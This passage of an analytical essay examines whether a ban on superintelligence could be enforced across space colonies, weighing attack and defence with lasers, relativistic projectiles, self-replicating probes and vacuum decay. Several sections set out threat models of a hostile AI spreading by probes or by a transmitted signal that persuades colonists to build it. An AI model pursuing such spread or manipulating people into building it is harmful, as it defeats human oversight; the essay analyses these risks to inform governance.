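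His first reason assumes that colonists will agree about the danger, but people who write about it today disagree. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that an AI catastrophe on one planet would almost certainly reach the others. *Space settlement and the time of perils* questions this, because an AI sent by radio would need someone at the other end to receive it. The Space Review suggests that millions of kilometres of vacuum might hold back even a superintelligence, and recommends isolated settlements for dangerous research. A colony that took this advice could break the agreement while sincerely believing that it was protecting everyone else.

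Honest disagreements would be hard to settle, because evidence from Earth would be years old on arrival and the two sides could not question engineers together. They could also make incompatible changes to the rules at the same time, and each accuse the other of a breach. With many colonies, the least cautious one would set the level of risk for all of them.

A colony committing this kind of breach might announce its plans openly and keep trading, so a regime that watched for signs of war, such as fleets and weapons, would miss the breach. The regime would need to know what each colony believed about the risk and argue the point before the colony decided.

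Trying to stop the breach by force could bring back the Hobbesian trap. From a distance, the colony can't tell whether a fleet is coming to switch off a computer or to conquer the planet, and it has years to decide which to believe. Other colonies would also see the fleet and might build forbidden AI to defend themselves. Relying on warships for enforcement therefore gives even peaceful colonies a reason to fear Earth.

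## Attack and defence across planetary, interstellar and intergalactic distances

Milan Ćirković's reply to Torres depends on his claim that defenders in space would have an overwhelming advantage. If he is right, space is defence-dominant, which means that holding a place takes far fewer resources than taking or destroying it. A colony that built a hostile superintelligence might then ruin itself without endangering its neighbours or Earth. If attack takes fewer resources than defence, a hostile superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone.

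Whether attack or defence has the advantage depends on distance, and so does the quality of the evidence. States have shot down their own satellites, so there are some real prices to compare for Earth orbit. For other planets and stars, there are only calculations and conjecture about who would be fighting.

### In Earth orbit

Many American officers and officials believe that offence has the advantage in orbit. Goodman, a major in the US Space Force, argues this in *Offensive Dominance in Space* by comparing costs. A new GPS navigation satellite costs about 497 million dollars, and worldwide service needs at least 24 of them, which cost about 11.9 billion dollars in total. Experimenters have jammed a drone's GPS receiver at close range with a 420-dollar radio, and amplifying the signal to a militarily useful range typically costs tens of thousands. In 2008 the United States spent between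 40 and 60 million dollars to destroy one of its own satellites, which was worth hundreds of millions. Goodman expects offence's advantage to grow because launches are getting cheaper, refuelling would let weapons manoeuvre more, and better tracking leaves satellites fewer places to hide. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, similarly argues that defenders in space lack the nearby supply bases, concealment and fortified positions that help defenders on land.

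Goodman compares the price of a weapon with the price of its target, but it is more useful to compare the cost of attacking with the cost of protecting the service the target provides, as Townsend (2020) does in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*. Townsend, a US Army officer, calls offence dominance in orbit a misperception. He agrees that an attacker has a strong advantage over a single satellite, which follows a predictable path and has no terrain to hide behind. Against a constellation, he judges the balance roughly neutral, depending on how many satellites it has and how easily the owner can replace them. If the attacker wants to deny a whole country the use of space, he thinks the defender has a slight advantage, because signals can move to other satellites, many of them owned by neutral companies. Goodman's example fits this, because the jammer blocks GPS in one region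 but leaves all 24 satellites working.

In orbit, the enforcer would often be the attacker, and the thousands of satellites supplying a gigawatt of computing would be a constellation in Townsend's sense.

### Between planets

Crawford and Baxter (2015) argue in *The lethality of interplanetary warfare* that societies able to travel between planets would command so much energy that a war of independence could threaten the survival of the human species. A moving object's energy grows with the square of its speed, so even without a warhead, a 1,000-tonne ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would hit with nearly 1,100 megatons, over twenty times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. At 10 per cent of the speed of light, it would hit with about 108,000 megatons. Colonists at Proxima Centauri would therefore know that a fleet sent to enforce AI restraint could wreck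 a planet, whatever orders it had been given.

Rocks could do damage at much lower speeds. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* gives 15 to 30 megatons for the object that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, and 50 megatons for the largest nuclear bomb. An asteroid 100 metres across, arriving at 20 kilometres per second, would release about 65 megatons. One practical reason not to worry is that a government able to steer such a rock could deliver ordinary bombs sooner and more accurately.

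Earth is also a worse place than Mars to be bombarded. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016) reports Crawford and Baxter's point that Earth's gravity speeds up whatever falls on it. Objects arriving from far away hit Earth at 11 kilometres per second or more, compared with at least 5 on Mars. At those minimum speeds, they hit Earth with about five times as much energy per kilogram. But settlers on Mars would depend on their domes, and the astrobiologist Charles Cockell notes in the same article that a large enough hole in one could kill thousands. He hopes that mutual vulnerability will keep the peace as it has between nuclear powers. Branwen (2009), in *Colder wars*, is more pessimistic. He thinks that asteroids could strike by surprise from many directions, and that the victim could not strike back and might not even know whom to blame. The last worry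 seems exaggerated within the solar system, because astronomers can calculate an orbit backwards. An anonymous attacker would have to divert the asteroid while nobody was watching.

Between planets, both sides could attack, but neither could protect itself. Earth could hit a chip factory on Mars, which can't dodge, but a Mars with its own industry could hit back, and a government afraid of that might leave the factory alone. The threat of mutual destruction may keep the peace, but it also protects anyone who violates the AI restrictions.

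The balance could also shift towards whoever used more of the solar system. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments might keep their own obedient AI systems on Earth and then lose to a hostile AI that had settled space. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much energy as falls on Earth, so the gap in resources could be enormous. A reader replied that an AI on Earth could wreck a giant space laser with one projectile, for far less than the laser cost to build. That may be true of the first laser, but thousands of them would be much harder to destroy.

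### Between galaxies

Goodman notes that military theorists agree that greater distance helps defenders, because only the attacker has to carry its forces across it. In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge applied this idea to a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda. He supposed that each galaxy held a civilisation that could use the energy of all the galaxy's stars and had reached technological maturity, meaning it had nearly all physically possible technologies. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours retold the argument in a 2026 video. Both conclude that a prepared defender could hold out almost indefinitely while using far fewer resources than the attacker.

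**Lasers.** The attacker would surround its stars with Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that capture nearly all of a star's light, and use the energy to power lasers. The victim would get no warning, because nothing travels ahead of the beam. If the lasers of a whole galaxy converged with 10³⁵ watts, they would supply enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about two milliseconds. (Wiblin gives a few microseconds, which is a slip.)

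The laser's weakness is that the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets are still easy to hit, since astronomers can calculate Earth's position tens of millions of years ahead, though not the billions that Wiblin mentions. But a habitat that changed its speed by just one metre per second would, if nothing else disturbed it, be about 158 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected it, roughly a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge therefore advises a nervous civilisation to take the hydrogen out of its stars and live off it in billions of habitats that keep changing course at random, so that attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog".

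*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned review of the essay, lists nine objections, and the most serious is that laser beams spread. A laser with a mirror of diameter D and light of wavelength λ produces, at distance L, a spot of radius

r = 1.22 × λ × L / D

Millidge thinks that mirrors thousands of kilometres across could hit a spot a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy, while the review puts the necessary diameter at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres. Neither estimate fits the diffraction formula. To hit a spot 300 kilometres in radius with infrared light of one micrometre, a laser in Andromeda would need a mirror about 10¹¹ metres across, or two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That is some 20,000 times as wide as a 5,000-kilometre mirror. The review's mirrors would focus the light to within 300 metres, much more tightly than the attack requires. A Dyson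 sphere the size of Earth's orbit would be wide enough, but its builders would have to keep the whole surface aligned to a fraction of a micrometre.

Correcting the optics does little to protect planets. A laser with a 5,000-kilometre mirror in Andromeda would produce a spot 5.8 million kilometres in radius. If many such lasers together used the whole output of one Sun-like star, the light in that spot would be about 2,700 times as intense as sunlight at Earth, and nobody on a planet's surface would survive. Beam spreading does make it harder to target single habitats, which supports Millidge's conclusion.

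The review is also right that lasers spread across a galaxy cannot coordinate during a battle, because messages between them take up to 100,000 years. They could still follow a plan made long in advance, so a first strike remains possible. Millidge suggests sheltering behind a black hole, but the review correctly points out that the hole's gravity bends light into the space behind it.

**Projectiles.** A relativistic kill vehicle is an object that moves at close to the speed of light and destroys its target by hitting it. One kilogram at 0.9c carries the energy of 28 megatons of TNT. Unlike a laser beam, the projectile can carry sensors and steer, so it can follow a habitat that has moved. But it travels slower than light, and the defender may see the launch before it arrives. The warning time over a distance d is

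warning = d/v − d/c

From Andromeda this comes to about 280,000 years for a projectile at 0.9c and 25,000 years at 0.99c.

Those years help because a defender only has to deflect the projectile, not destroy it. Space is so empty that a small sideways push will make the projectile miss, as long as the push is more than it can correct with its own fuel. The defender can provide that push by using a laser to boil material off one side of the projectile. Dust in its path would also help, because hitting a one-milligram grain at 0.99c releases as much energy as 130 tonnes of TNT.

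The review disputes that deflection takes little energy. It calculates that pushing a million-tonne projectile 100 kilometres off course takes about 10²⁰ joules, roughly what humanity uses in two months. But at 0.9c the projectile carries about a million times as much energy, so the attacker still uses far more energy than the defender.

The calculation also overestimates the time available to the defender. It allows 4,000 seconds, the time the projectile needs to cover the last light-hour. But the light that reveals the projectile at that distance takes an hour to arrive, leaving only 400 seconds. A laser beam fired at once would meet the projectile about 210 seconds before impact, so the push must be about 19 times as strong. The energy required is still only a sixty-thousandth of the projectile's, but delivering it within minutes would take hundreds of thousands of times the power that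 humanity uses today. Sensors and lasers far out in space would allow more time, and a civilisation with neither could not defend itself at all.

**Invasion ships.** Ships that intend to occupy a place have to slow down first, and this is expensive. A rocket that must change its speed by Δv, with exhaust leaving at speed u, needs a starting mass of

starting mass = final mass × e^(Δv/u)

If an invading ship has to brake from 0.1c and its exhaust leaves at 0.03c, it needs 28 tonnes for every tonne that arrives. If it also had to carry the fuel for speeding up, it would need almost 790. Wiblin says that equipment for slowing down adds about the same amount again, but that estimate is far too low. The exhaust would point at the defenders and could be visible for thousands of years. According to the review, a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas between the stars, needs no fuel to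 brake, though it would glow. The invaders would then face an enemy with all its industry nearby, while their own supplies were millions of years away.

If these calculations hold, conquest uses up more resources than it yields. Wiblin points out that even an AI that wanted nothing but paperclips would end up with more of them by staying in its own galaxy. He and Millidge allow for two exceptions, where the attacker hates the other side enough to accept the loss or the defender is too young or careless to have prepared.

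### The same weapons at four light-years

Real colonies would meet their first neighbours at distances of a few light-years, and several steps of the argument become weaker there.

| | Andromeda | Proxima Centauri |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the information when a laser beam arrives | 5 million years | 8.5 years |
| Mirror needed for a spot 300 km in radius | about 96 million km | about 160 km |
| Drift of a habitat that changed speed by 1 m/s | about 158 billion km | about 270,000 km |
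| Longest warning of a projectile at 0.9c | about 280,000 years | about 6 months |
| Longest warning of a projectile at 0.99c | about 25,000 years | about 16 days |

A laser that can reach Proxima is a large engineering project but needs no Dyson-sized mirror. Dodging the beam is also much harder, even though the attacker has a large area to search. Suppose a habitat near the Sun accelerates steadily at a millionth of a metre per second squared, in a direction the attacker cannot guess. In the 8.5 years light takes for the round trip, the habitat moves 36 million kilometres, or 0.24 astronomical units (one unit is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun). The attacker would have to search an area with room for 14 billion spots of 300 kilometres in radius.

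However, the attacker could widen the beam to cover the whole area. Proxima is a dim star, and if a colony there used all its light, the habitat would receive only about a ninth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A star as bright as the Sun at the same distance would deliver about 70 times Earth's sunlight and heat the habitat to more than 500 °C. Alpha Centauri A, which is slightly farther away than Proxima, is brighter than the Sun. To survive such a beam, the habitat would have to accelerate about eight times as hard for as long as the threat lasted, and Earth could not be moved out of the way at all.

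The warning of a projectile is also short. Sixteen days is the best case, which assumes that somebody is watching the right star, recognises the launch and sends the alarm at once. If nobody notices the launch and sensors first detect the projectile a light-hour away, it will arrive 36 seconds after the detection.

Millidge accepts that attacker and defender would be more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, with the defender keeping only a small advantage. The strongest remaining deterrent is the attacker's uncertainty about whether it would kill everybody. According to Nautilus, Janne Korhonen argued in 2013 that aliens would hesitate to attack Earth because any survivors could multiply, learn from the attacker's technology and retaliate, and neighbouring civilisations might join them. Colonists could have the same protection, but only if some of them lived away from planets, in places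 that a first strike would miss.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone predicted that attackers would win conflicts between star systems. Stone argued that countries take centuries to build, but nuclear weapons can destroy one within an hour. Stone now thinks basic physics favours the defence, though by an amount that is hard to pin down. The two positions are compatible if they concern different targets. A planet is easy to destroy, like a city under nuclear attack, but a population scattered through space is very hard to wipe out.

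### What the defender would have to give up

The comparison of weapons leaves out the output a civilisation loses by scattering. The most efficient way to use a star is probably to build large structures close to it, but these can't change course quickly enough to escape a laser. If fear of attack keeps a civilisation from building them, everything they would have produced should count as part of the burden of defence.

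Dispersal would hurt computing more than most industries. Two processors an astronomical unit apart need almost 17 minutes to exchange a question and an answer, so an AI spread over many distant habitats would think slowly. A dense one would be fast, but it would sit in one place and give off its heat there. This helps enforcement slightly, because a violator who wanted the most powerful AI possible would be tempted to concentrate it, which would make it easier to target. However, the attacker's own lasers and collectors are also large structures and just as exposed.

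The review argues that scattering would probably not hide anyone. Habitats that together use as much energy as a Dyson sphere must give off as much heat, however far apart they are, and telescopes could detect it. That heat would help guide projectiles, which can detect it as they approach, and would help an attacker at Proxima, whose information would be only a few years old. It would hardly help an attacker aiming a laser from Andromeda, because the heat detected there would have been emitted millions of years ago.

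All these estimates assume no surprises in physics. An invader who could build a wormhole and send one end ahead on a small ship could bring reinforcements through it, without a long supply line. The defenders could use wormholes too, so it is unclear who would win. Habitats and lasers also would not stop vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the present laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light.

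### Probes that multiply in empty systems

The calculations so far concern attacks on inhabited places, but most stars would have no inhabitants for a very long time, and an attacker could go there first. A self-replicating probe (or von Neumann probe) is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. Nobody has built one, but Stone is certain that they are possible, and in 2025 guessed that there was a 75 per cent chance they could end a galaxy-wide civilisation.

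Probes that can build weapons on arrival would avoid most of the attacker's handicaps. According to the unsigned review, one probe that settled unnoticed near its target could build thousands of projectiles there and launch them from so close that the defenders would have hardly any warning. Wiblin considers this the attacker's ideal long-term strategy, but thinks defenders could eliminate such probes if they watched their whole galaxy closely enough.

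A single arriving probe would be easy to miss. A 1,000-tonne probe that took ten years to brake from a tenth of the speed of light would release energy at an average of about 1.4 terawatts, a small fraction of what humanity uses. Even if all of that energy became visible light, spread evenly in all directions, no present telescope could see it from a light-year away. A braking fleet would therefore give its victims warning only if it were large.

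What the probe could then do depends on how fast it copies itself. If a monitor in an uninhabited system as far away as Proxima raised the alarm when the copying began, a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive about 47 years later. In that time, one probe would become about 140 trillion if the number doubled every year and material did not run out, or fewer than 700 if it doubled every five years. Both rates are guesses. The fleet could still deal with the probes at the slower rate, but would be hopelessly outnumbered at the faster one.

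A rogue colony's AI might therefore leave its neighbours alone for centuries and still come to threaten them by taking the empty stars around them. In a defence-dominant galaxy, the AI would be very hard to remove from any system it had settled, because the first to arrive can hold a system with a small share of its resources. Wiblin expects the brief period of settlement to decide almost permanently who owns what. That rewards people who leave early, including those who do so to escape an agreement.

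### Why the violator gains more than its neighbours

The defender's advantage can be written as a single number k. If a defender spends D, an attacker has to spend

A = k × D

to overcome it. Nobody knows k, but suppose it is 100 and the violator spends a tenth of its star's output on defence. An attacker then needs the output of ten stars. A thousand colonies could provide this for 1 per cent of their output each, while five colonies could not manage it if they gave everything they had. Enforcement by force would need a large coalition, whose members would be at different distances and would hear of the breach in different years.

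The same number applies to attacks on neighbouring colonies. To conquer one that spends a tenth of its star's output on defence, a violator with one star would also need ten stars. By this estimate, a breach stays local until the violator's probes have settled enough empty systems to reach that total.

But the number k in Millidge's essay applies to two equal, technologically mature opponents, and according to the unsigned review such equality would be unusual. AI restraint makes it even less likely, because only the violator has a superintelligence. Its better weapons might remove almost all of its neighbours' defensive advantage, and its better defences would increase its own. The enforcers would have to overcome both the distance and a better-equipped enemy. Defence dominance therefore protects a violator fairly reliably, but it protects law-abiding neighbours only if they can resist a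 more advanced opponent.

The regime could narrow the gap by requiring every colony to have distant sensors, scattered habitats and automated lasers before it needs them. These defences might not need a superintelligence to run them. But they would take a lot of a young colony's resources, and a colony that later broke the agreement could use the same defences to keep the enforcers out.

A violator is most vulnerable in its early years, when it may have one chip factory on one planet, a few reactors, and no network of sensors or lasers beyond that planet. A single projectile could end the attempt, but it could also kill many settlers who had no part in it. Within the solar system, a ship or missile might arrive during that period. One sent from Earth to Proxima at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive decades after the breach, and by then the violator might have become the kind of prepared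 defender that Millidge describes.

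## Harms that a colony's neighbours could not defend against

If the estimates for lasers and projectiles are roughly right, a colony with scattered habitats and good sensors could live near a hostile superintelligence for a long time. Those estimates do not cover undefendable harms, which one colony could inflict on others and no defence of theirs could stop. If such harms are possible, a breach of AI restraint four light-years away matters to Earth however good its defences are.

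Vacuum decay, a possible collapse of the present laws of physics, is the best candidate for a harm that neighbours could not defend against. Some writers also worry that a hostile AI could spread between colonies as a signal, or that a colony could make its own inhabitants suffer terribly where nobody outside could reach them.

### Vacuum decay

Physicists describe the world as a set of fields that fill all of space, and particles such as electrons are small disturbances in them. The vacuum is the arrangement of these fields with the least energy, and it determines which particles exist, how heavy they are and how they interact. One of the fields, the Higgs field, gives many particles their mass. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares its present value to a boulder at the bottom of a valley, which rolls back if pushed a little way up the side.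 Since the 1970s physicists have speculated that there is a lower valley farther out. If there is, the present vacuum is metastable, which means that it withstands small pushes but a large enough one would carry it into the lower valley.

The change would begin in one tiny region. *Destroying the universe*, an essay from 2026, compares this to the bubbles in a fizzy drink. Converting the vacuum inside a bubble releases energy in proportion to its volume, while making the wall around it costs energy in proportion to its area. For a bubble of radius R, the energy is

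E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

where σ is the cost per square metre of wall and ε the energy released per cubic metre. (The formula treats the wall as thin, which is a simplification for the Higgs field.) A bubble smaller than R = 2σ/ε shrinks and disappears. A larger one releases more energy than it costs as it grows, and its wall soon moves at almost the speed of light.

Chemistry as we know it would be impossible inside a bubble of vacuum decay. Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated in 1980 that the interior would probably also collapse under gravity, so nothing new could evolve there. If somebody at Proxima Centauri triggered the decay, the bubble's wall would reach Earth about 4.25 years later. Light from the event would arrive at almost the same moment, so nobody would have any warning. No shield made of matter could survive a change in the laws that hold matter together.

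Vacuum decay would matter to an enforcement regime only if a machine could trigger it. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz calculated in 2018 that, if present theory holds, the vacuum should otherwise last about 10¹³⁹ years. The universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

### What twenty physicists thought

In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the first structured survey of experts on the subject. They contacted 105 researchers in quantum field theory and cosmology, and 20 answered without seeing each other's responses. Of the 20, 17 had published on vacuum decay and half were professors.

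| Question | Mean answer | How the answers were spread |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that the vacuum is only metastable? | 45.6% | Seven gave 0–10%, six gave 50%, seven gave 70–95% |
| If it is, how likely is it that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay? | 18.8% | Eleven gave 0%, five gave 90–100%, one gave 10%, one gave 50% |

The second mean does not fit the published counts. Five answers of at least 90 per cent, one of 50 and one of 10 add up to at least 510, so the mean for 20 people must be at least 25.5 per cent. Either the mean or the counts must be wrong. The error matters little, because a mean gives almost no information when most answers lie at the two extremes.

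On the first question, most respondents (fourteen) started from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, which predicts a metastable vacuum. Thirteen of them doubted that the theory holds at energies far beyond those reached in any experiment. Of these thirteen, six concluded that the prediction was probably wrong, four that nobody could make a prediction, and three that the theory was still the best guide available.

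On the second question, four of the eleven who answered zero argued that if decay could be triggered, it would have happened already, either in the heat after the Big Bang or in some violent event since. The five at the other extreme argued that a determined civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow, but that principle is too strong. In the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Lukas Finnveden points out that physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could ever make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. Reaching the lower valley might be impossible too.

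The sample is small and probably biased. Some physicists refused to take part because they feared newspapers would turn the results into a scare about existing particle accelerators, and Stone and colleagues suspect the same fear led some respondents to give low numbers. *Vacuum Decay*, a version of the results written for a web forum, adds that scientists in China could not open the online questionnaire. Among respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own answers highly, the mean on the second question was 36.3 per cent.

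### How hard it would be to trigger

*Destroying the universe* puts the energy required to trigger vacuum decay at less than a kilojoule, or about a quarter of a food calorie. The difficulty is in arranging that energy. Roughly a thousand Higgs bosons, the particles of the Higgs field, would have to converge on one point as a spherical shell, with each boson spread over the whole shell. They decay almost at once, so somebody would have to make them on the spot. Collisions between muons and antimuons (heavy relatives of the electron and its antiparticle) can produce Higgs bosons, but each boson flies off from a single point in a single direction, and debris from failed collisions would spoil the pattern. The muon accelerator would be about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Creating extreme heat by smashing many particles together does not help, because vacuum decay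 remains extremely unlikely at every temperature.

Tiny black holes might also trigger vacuum decay. Some physicists think bubbles of the new vacuum would form around them, as bubbles form at scratches in a glass, though the essay gives this only a 20 per cent chance of being right. The simplest way to make such a black hole is to collide two particles at the Planck energy, at which gravity between single particles becomes strong. With existing methods, the accelerator would be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* considers stronger acceleration that would shrink the accelerator to the size of the comet cloud around the Sun, and calls the possibility a reason for concern to every civilisation in the universe.

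The 2026 essay combines its guesses in three steps. It gives a 70 per cent chance that the Higgs field is metastable, a 10 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could then arrange the bosons, and a 30 per cent chance that it could make the black holes if they worked:

0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.3)] ≈ 0.11

It adds an 80 per cent chance that the vacuum is unstable in some other way, which only a theory of quantum gravity could explain, and a 20 per cent chance that somebody could exploit this:

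0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

The chance that at least one route works is then

1 − (1 − 0.11) × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.25

The arithmetic is right, but every input is one physicist's judgement, and nobody has studied in detail how a civilisation might use the quantum-gravity route.

The essay also weakens the argument that decay would already have happened. The most energetic cosmic ray ever detected could collide with a proton at about 50 times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator on Earth. Since such collisions have happened throughout Earth's history, present accelerators are safe. But each of these collisions involves only two particles, so they provide no evidence about a machine built to collide a thousand particles at once.

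The size of the equipment would make violations easier to detect. A monitor at the same star could hardly overlook an accelerator millions of kilometres long, while a data centre running a forbidden AI might fit in one building. But a superintelligence might find a smaller method, which gives the regime another reason to ban superintelligence.

Somebody would also need a motive. *Vacuum Decay* suggests several, including wanting to run an experiment whose risks they accept but their neighbours do not, or to gain supremacy through threats. A credible threat would prevent enforcement by force, because no coalition would send a fleet against a colony able to destroy everyone within reach. Earth has a partial precedent in Sundial, a bomb of about 10,000 megatons that the physicist Edward Teller proposed in the 1950s but nobody built.

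### AI sent as a signal

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord writes that diseases, wars and tyrannies on one planet make the same troubles somewhat more likely on others, but that the risks from vacuum decay and unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) are "almost completely correlated", so that either catastrophe on one planet would almost certainly reach the others. As far as anyone knows, he is right about vacuum decay.

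AI sent by signal is different, Rendall argues in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, because somebody has to record the signal, load it onto chips and run it. Some settlers will have left Earth to escape its people or its dangers, and could refuse to listen. Rendall concedes that controls on listening would be imperfect, since even totalitarian states failed to stop everyone from hearing foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at tempting people to tune in. But humanity would survive even if only a few colonies kept it out.

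Distance makes it very unlikely that a colony would receive an AI model by accident. Over the distance to Proxima, the four-watt laser on NASA's Psyche spacecraft would deliver about one bit every 20 minutes, so a one-terabyte model would take about 320 million years to arrive. A 1.3-gigawatt laser would cut this to a year. A superintelligence could probably build one, or use larger mirrors, but the receiving colony would still need a big telescope pointed in the right direction and a computer able to run the model.

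Instead of sending itself, a hostile AI could send a cure for a disease, a design for a better chip or a persuasive argument that the ban on superintelligence was a mistake, and the colonists might then build the dangerous machine themselves. Limiting the amount of data helps less with this, because even at one bit per second a colony would receive about four megabytes a year, the text of several long novels.

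Enforcement relies on keeping the channel open. A colony that receives coded chip licences or new rules from Earth has to listen for them, and anyone who captured the transmitter could use it to send other messages. Short messages in a fixed format would reduce this danger, but they would also prevent Earth from arguing with a colony that doubted the rules.

One commenter on Rendall's essay objects that a hostile AI would not need anybody to receive it, because sending an automated killer probe is far easier than sending a human colony. Rendall doubts that an AI would bother attacking a few hermit settlements, but another commenter thinks that an AI seeking raw materials would. A probe is an ordinary attack, against which a well-prepared colony has some chance, and a signal is harmless to people who refuse to run it. AI sent by signal is therefore not strictly an undefendable harm, although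 a careless colony that ran it could become a second source of danger.

### Suffering that nobody outside can reach

A colony can do great harm without touching its neighbours if its own people live miserable lives. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* cites Milan Ćirković's calculation that about 10⁴⁶ people per century could come into existence if humans settled the Virgo supercluster, the large group of galaxies around the Milky Way. Suffering could occur on the same scale.

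If computers can run minds that suffer, the number of victims need not depend on how many people a planet can feed. Nobody knows whether a computer could run such a mind on the roughly 20 watts a human brain uses, but if it could, a one-gigawatt data centre could hold 50 million of them. Limits on computing power adopted for other reasons would also limit how many there could be.

Neighbours would have trouble finding out whether a colony was using its computers to torment minds, because a telescope would pick up the same heat if the computers were forecasting the weather. Even if somebody got word out, a defence-dominant setting would protect the tormentors as well as anyone else. Strictly, this is not an undefendable harm either, since the neighbours are safe, but they could not end it.

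Stone thinks the most likely motive for destroying a galactic civilisation would be to stop suffering on a vast scale. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* considers leaving a "back door" that would allow such destruction if every attempt to prevent the suffering had failed. This would be very dangerous, because vacuum decay would kill those living well along with those suffering, and whoever triggered it would be acting on evidence that might be years old or forged.

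In *JordanStone's Quick takes*, Stone asks whether the point of no return might come as early as a self-sustaining colony on Mars. That seems too early, because a force from Earth could still reach Mars within about three years. A colony at another star is a much better candidate.

### How small risks add up

Stone's formula for cumulative risk, P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t), implies that a large civilisation would eventually suffer a harm it could not defend against, even if each colony were extremely careful. If p is one in a million per century and there are a million systems, P is 63 per cent in a single century, with an average of one disaster per century.

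For small risks, a designer can turn the formula round to find how safe each system must be:

p ≈ −ln(1 − P) / (N × t)

Suppose people want to keep the total risk across ten billion settled systems at 1 per cent for a billion years. A billion years is ten million centuries, so N × t is 10¹⁷, and p has to be about 10⁻¹⁹ per system per century. That is roughly the chance of throwing 63 heads in a row with a fair coin.

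Commenting on Stone's essay, Ord thinks it might not be very hard to reduce the risk to 1 per cent per century within a few centuries, but he doubts anyone could reach the much lower figures that billions of settlements would require. He adds that the actual risk has to be that low, but nobody has to be 99.99999999999 per cent sure that it is.

Settlement also reduces some risks, and Ord offers a simple model of the trade-off. In each century, each planet has a 10 per cent chance of destroying only itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everybody. If any planets survive the century, their people resettle the rest. With n planets, the chance that humanity ends in a given century is approximately 0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000 when n is small. The table uses the exact formula.

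| Settled planets | Chance per century that humanity ends |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

With Ord's inputs, which he chose arbitrarily, the safest number of planets is six. That number hardly depends on each planet's chance of destroying everybody. If that chance were a million times lower, the safest number would rise only to twelve. But the lower chance would greatly reduce the risk of settling more planets than that. Humanity is no safer on about 105,000 planets than on one with Ord's figures, whereas with the lower chance it would reach that point at about 105 billion.

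*Mitigating x-risk through modularity* describes the same process of resettlement in animals. Each local population eventually dies out, but pioneers from elsewhere reoccupy the empty areas fast enough for the species to persist. Colonies a few light-years apart could resettle each other within a century, as the model assumes, if their ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, but isolated colonies could not.

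### Weak points in the sum

The formula treats each colony's risk as independent, but the same physics applies to all of them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a machine can trigger vacuum decay, and that p is one in 100,000 if so and zero if not. The average p is still one in a million, but a million systems now face a risk of about 10 per cent per century instead of 63, and the total can never exceed 10 per cent, however many systems people settle. Stone's near-certainty therefore applies only if at least one undefendable harm is physically possible.

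N is also uncertain. Ord suspects that doubling the population of a well-governed system would not double the risk, but that doubling the number of independently governed systems might. A thousand systems under one effective authority might count as a single system.

Light delay gives most people some extra time. Suppose a million systems are spread evenly over a disc 100,000 light-years across and trigger r = 0.01 decays per year between them. After T years, the number expected to have reached a planet near the centre is

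n = r × T³ / (3R²)

where R is the radius, 50,000 light-years. This reaches one after about 9,100 years, although the first decay would probably happen within a century or two. But the doomed planets could do nothing with the extra time, since no news of a decay can outrun it.

People could escape only by being far away and still moving outwards. *Destroying the universe* models ships that spread between galaxies at almost the speed of light. If the settlers set off an average of a thousand vacuum decays within the region that light can ever cross, about 1.2 per cent of the settled galaxies would survive, nearly all at the frontier. If the ships were noticeably slower, the bubbles would catch the frontier and almost nothing would be left.

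The most important assumption is that p stays constant. If p falls by a steady percentage each century, a civilisation can grow for ever and still have a good chance of survival, because the speed of light prevents the number of colonies from growing faster than roughly the cube of time. Near the Sun there are about four stars per 1,000 cubic light-years, so settlers spreading at a tenth of the speed of light would hold about 17t³ systems after t centuries. If p starts at one in a million and falls by a fifth every century, the chance of disaster over all future time is about 4 per cent. If it falls by a tenth, the chance is about 56 per cent, and if it never falls, disaster is eventually certain.

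Nobody knows whether p would rise or fall. Better institutions could lower it, but cheaper technology could raise it, much as Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made from glass and a battery would raise the danger on Earth.

### Stone's guesses and the replies

Stone's essay gives two percentages for each harm that might destroy a galactic civilisation, and calls them guesses. The last column multiplies them.

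| Possible harm | Chance that it is real | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Changes to the constants of nature | 10% | 100% | 10% |
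| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
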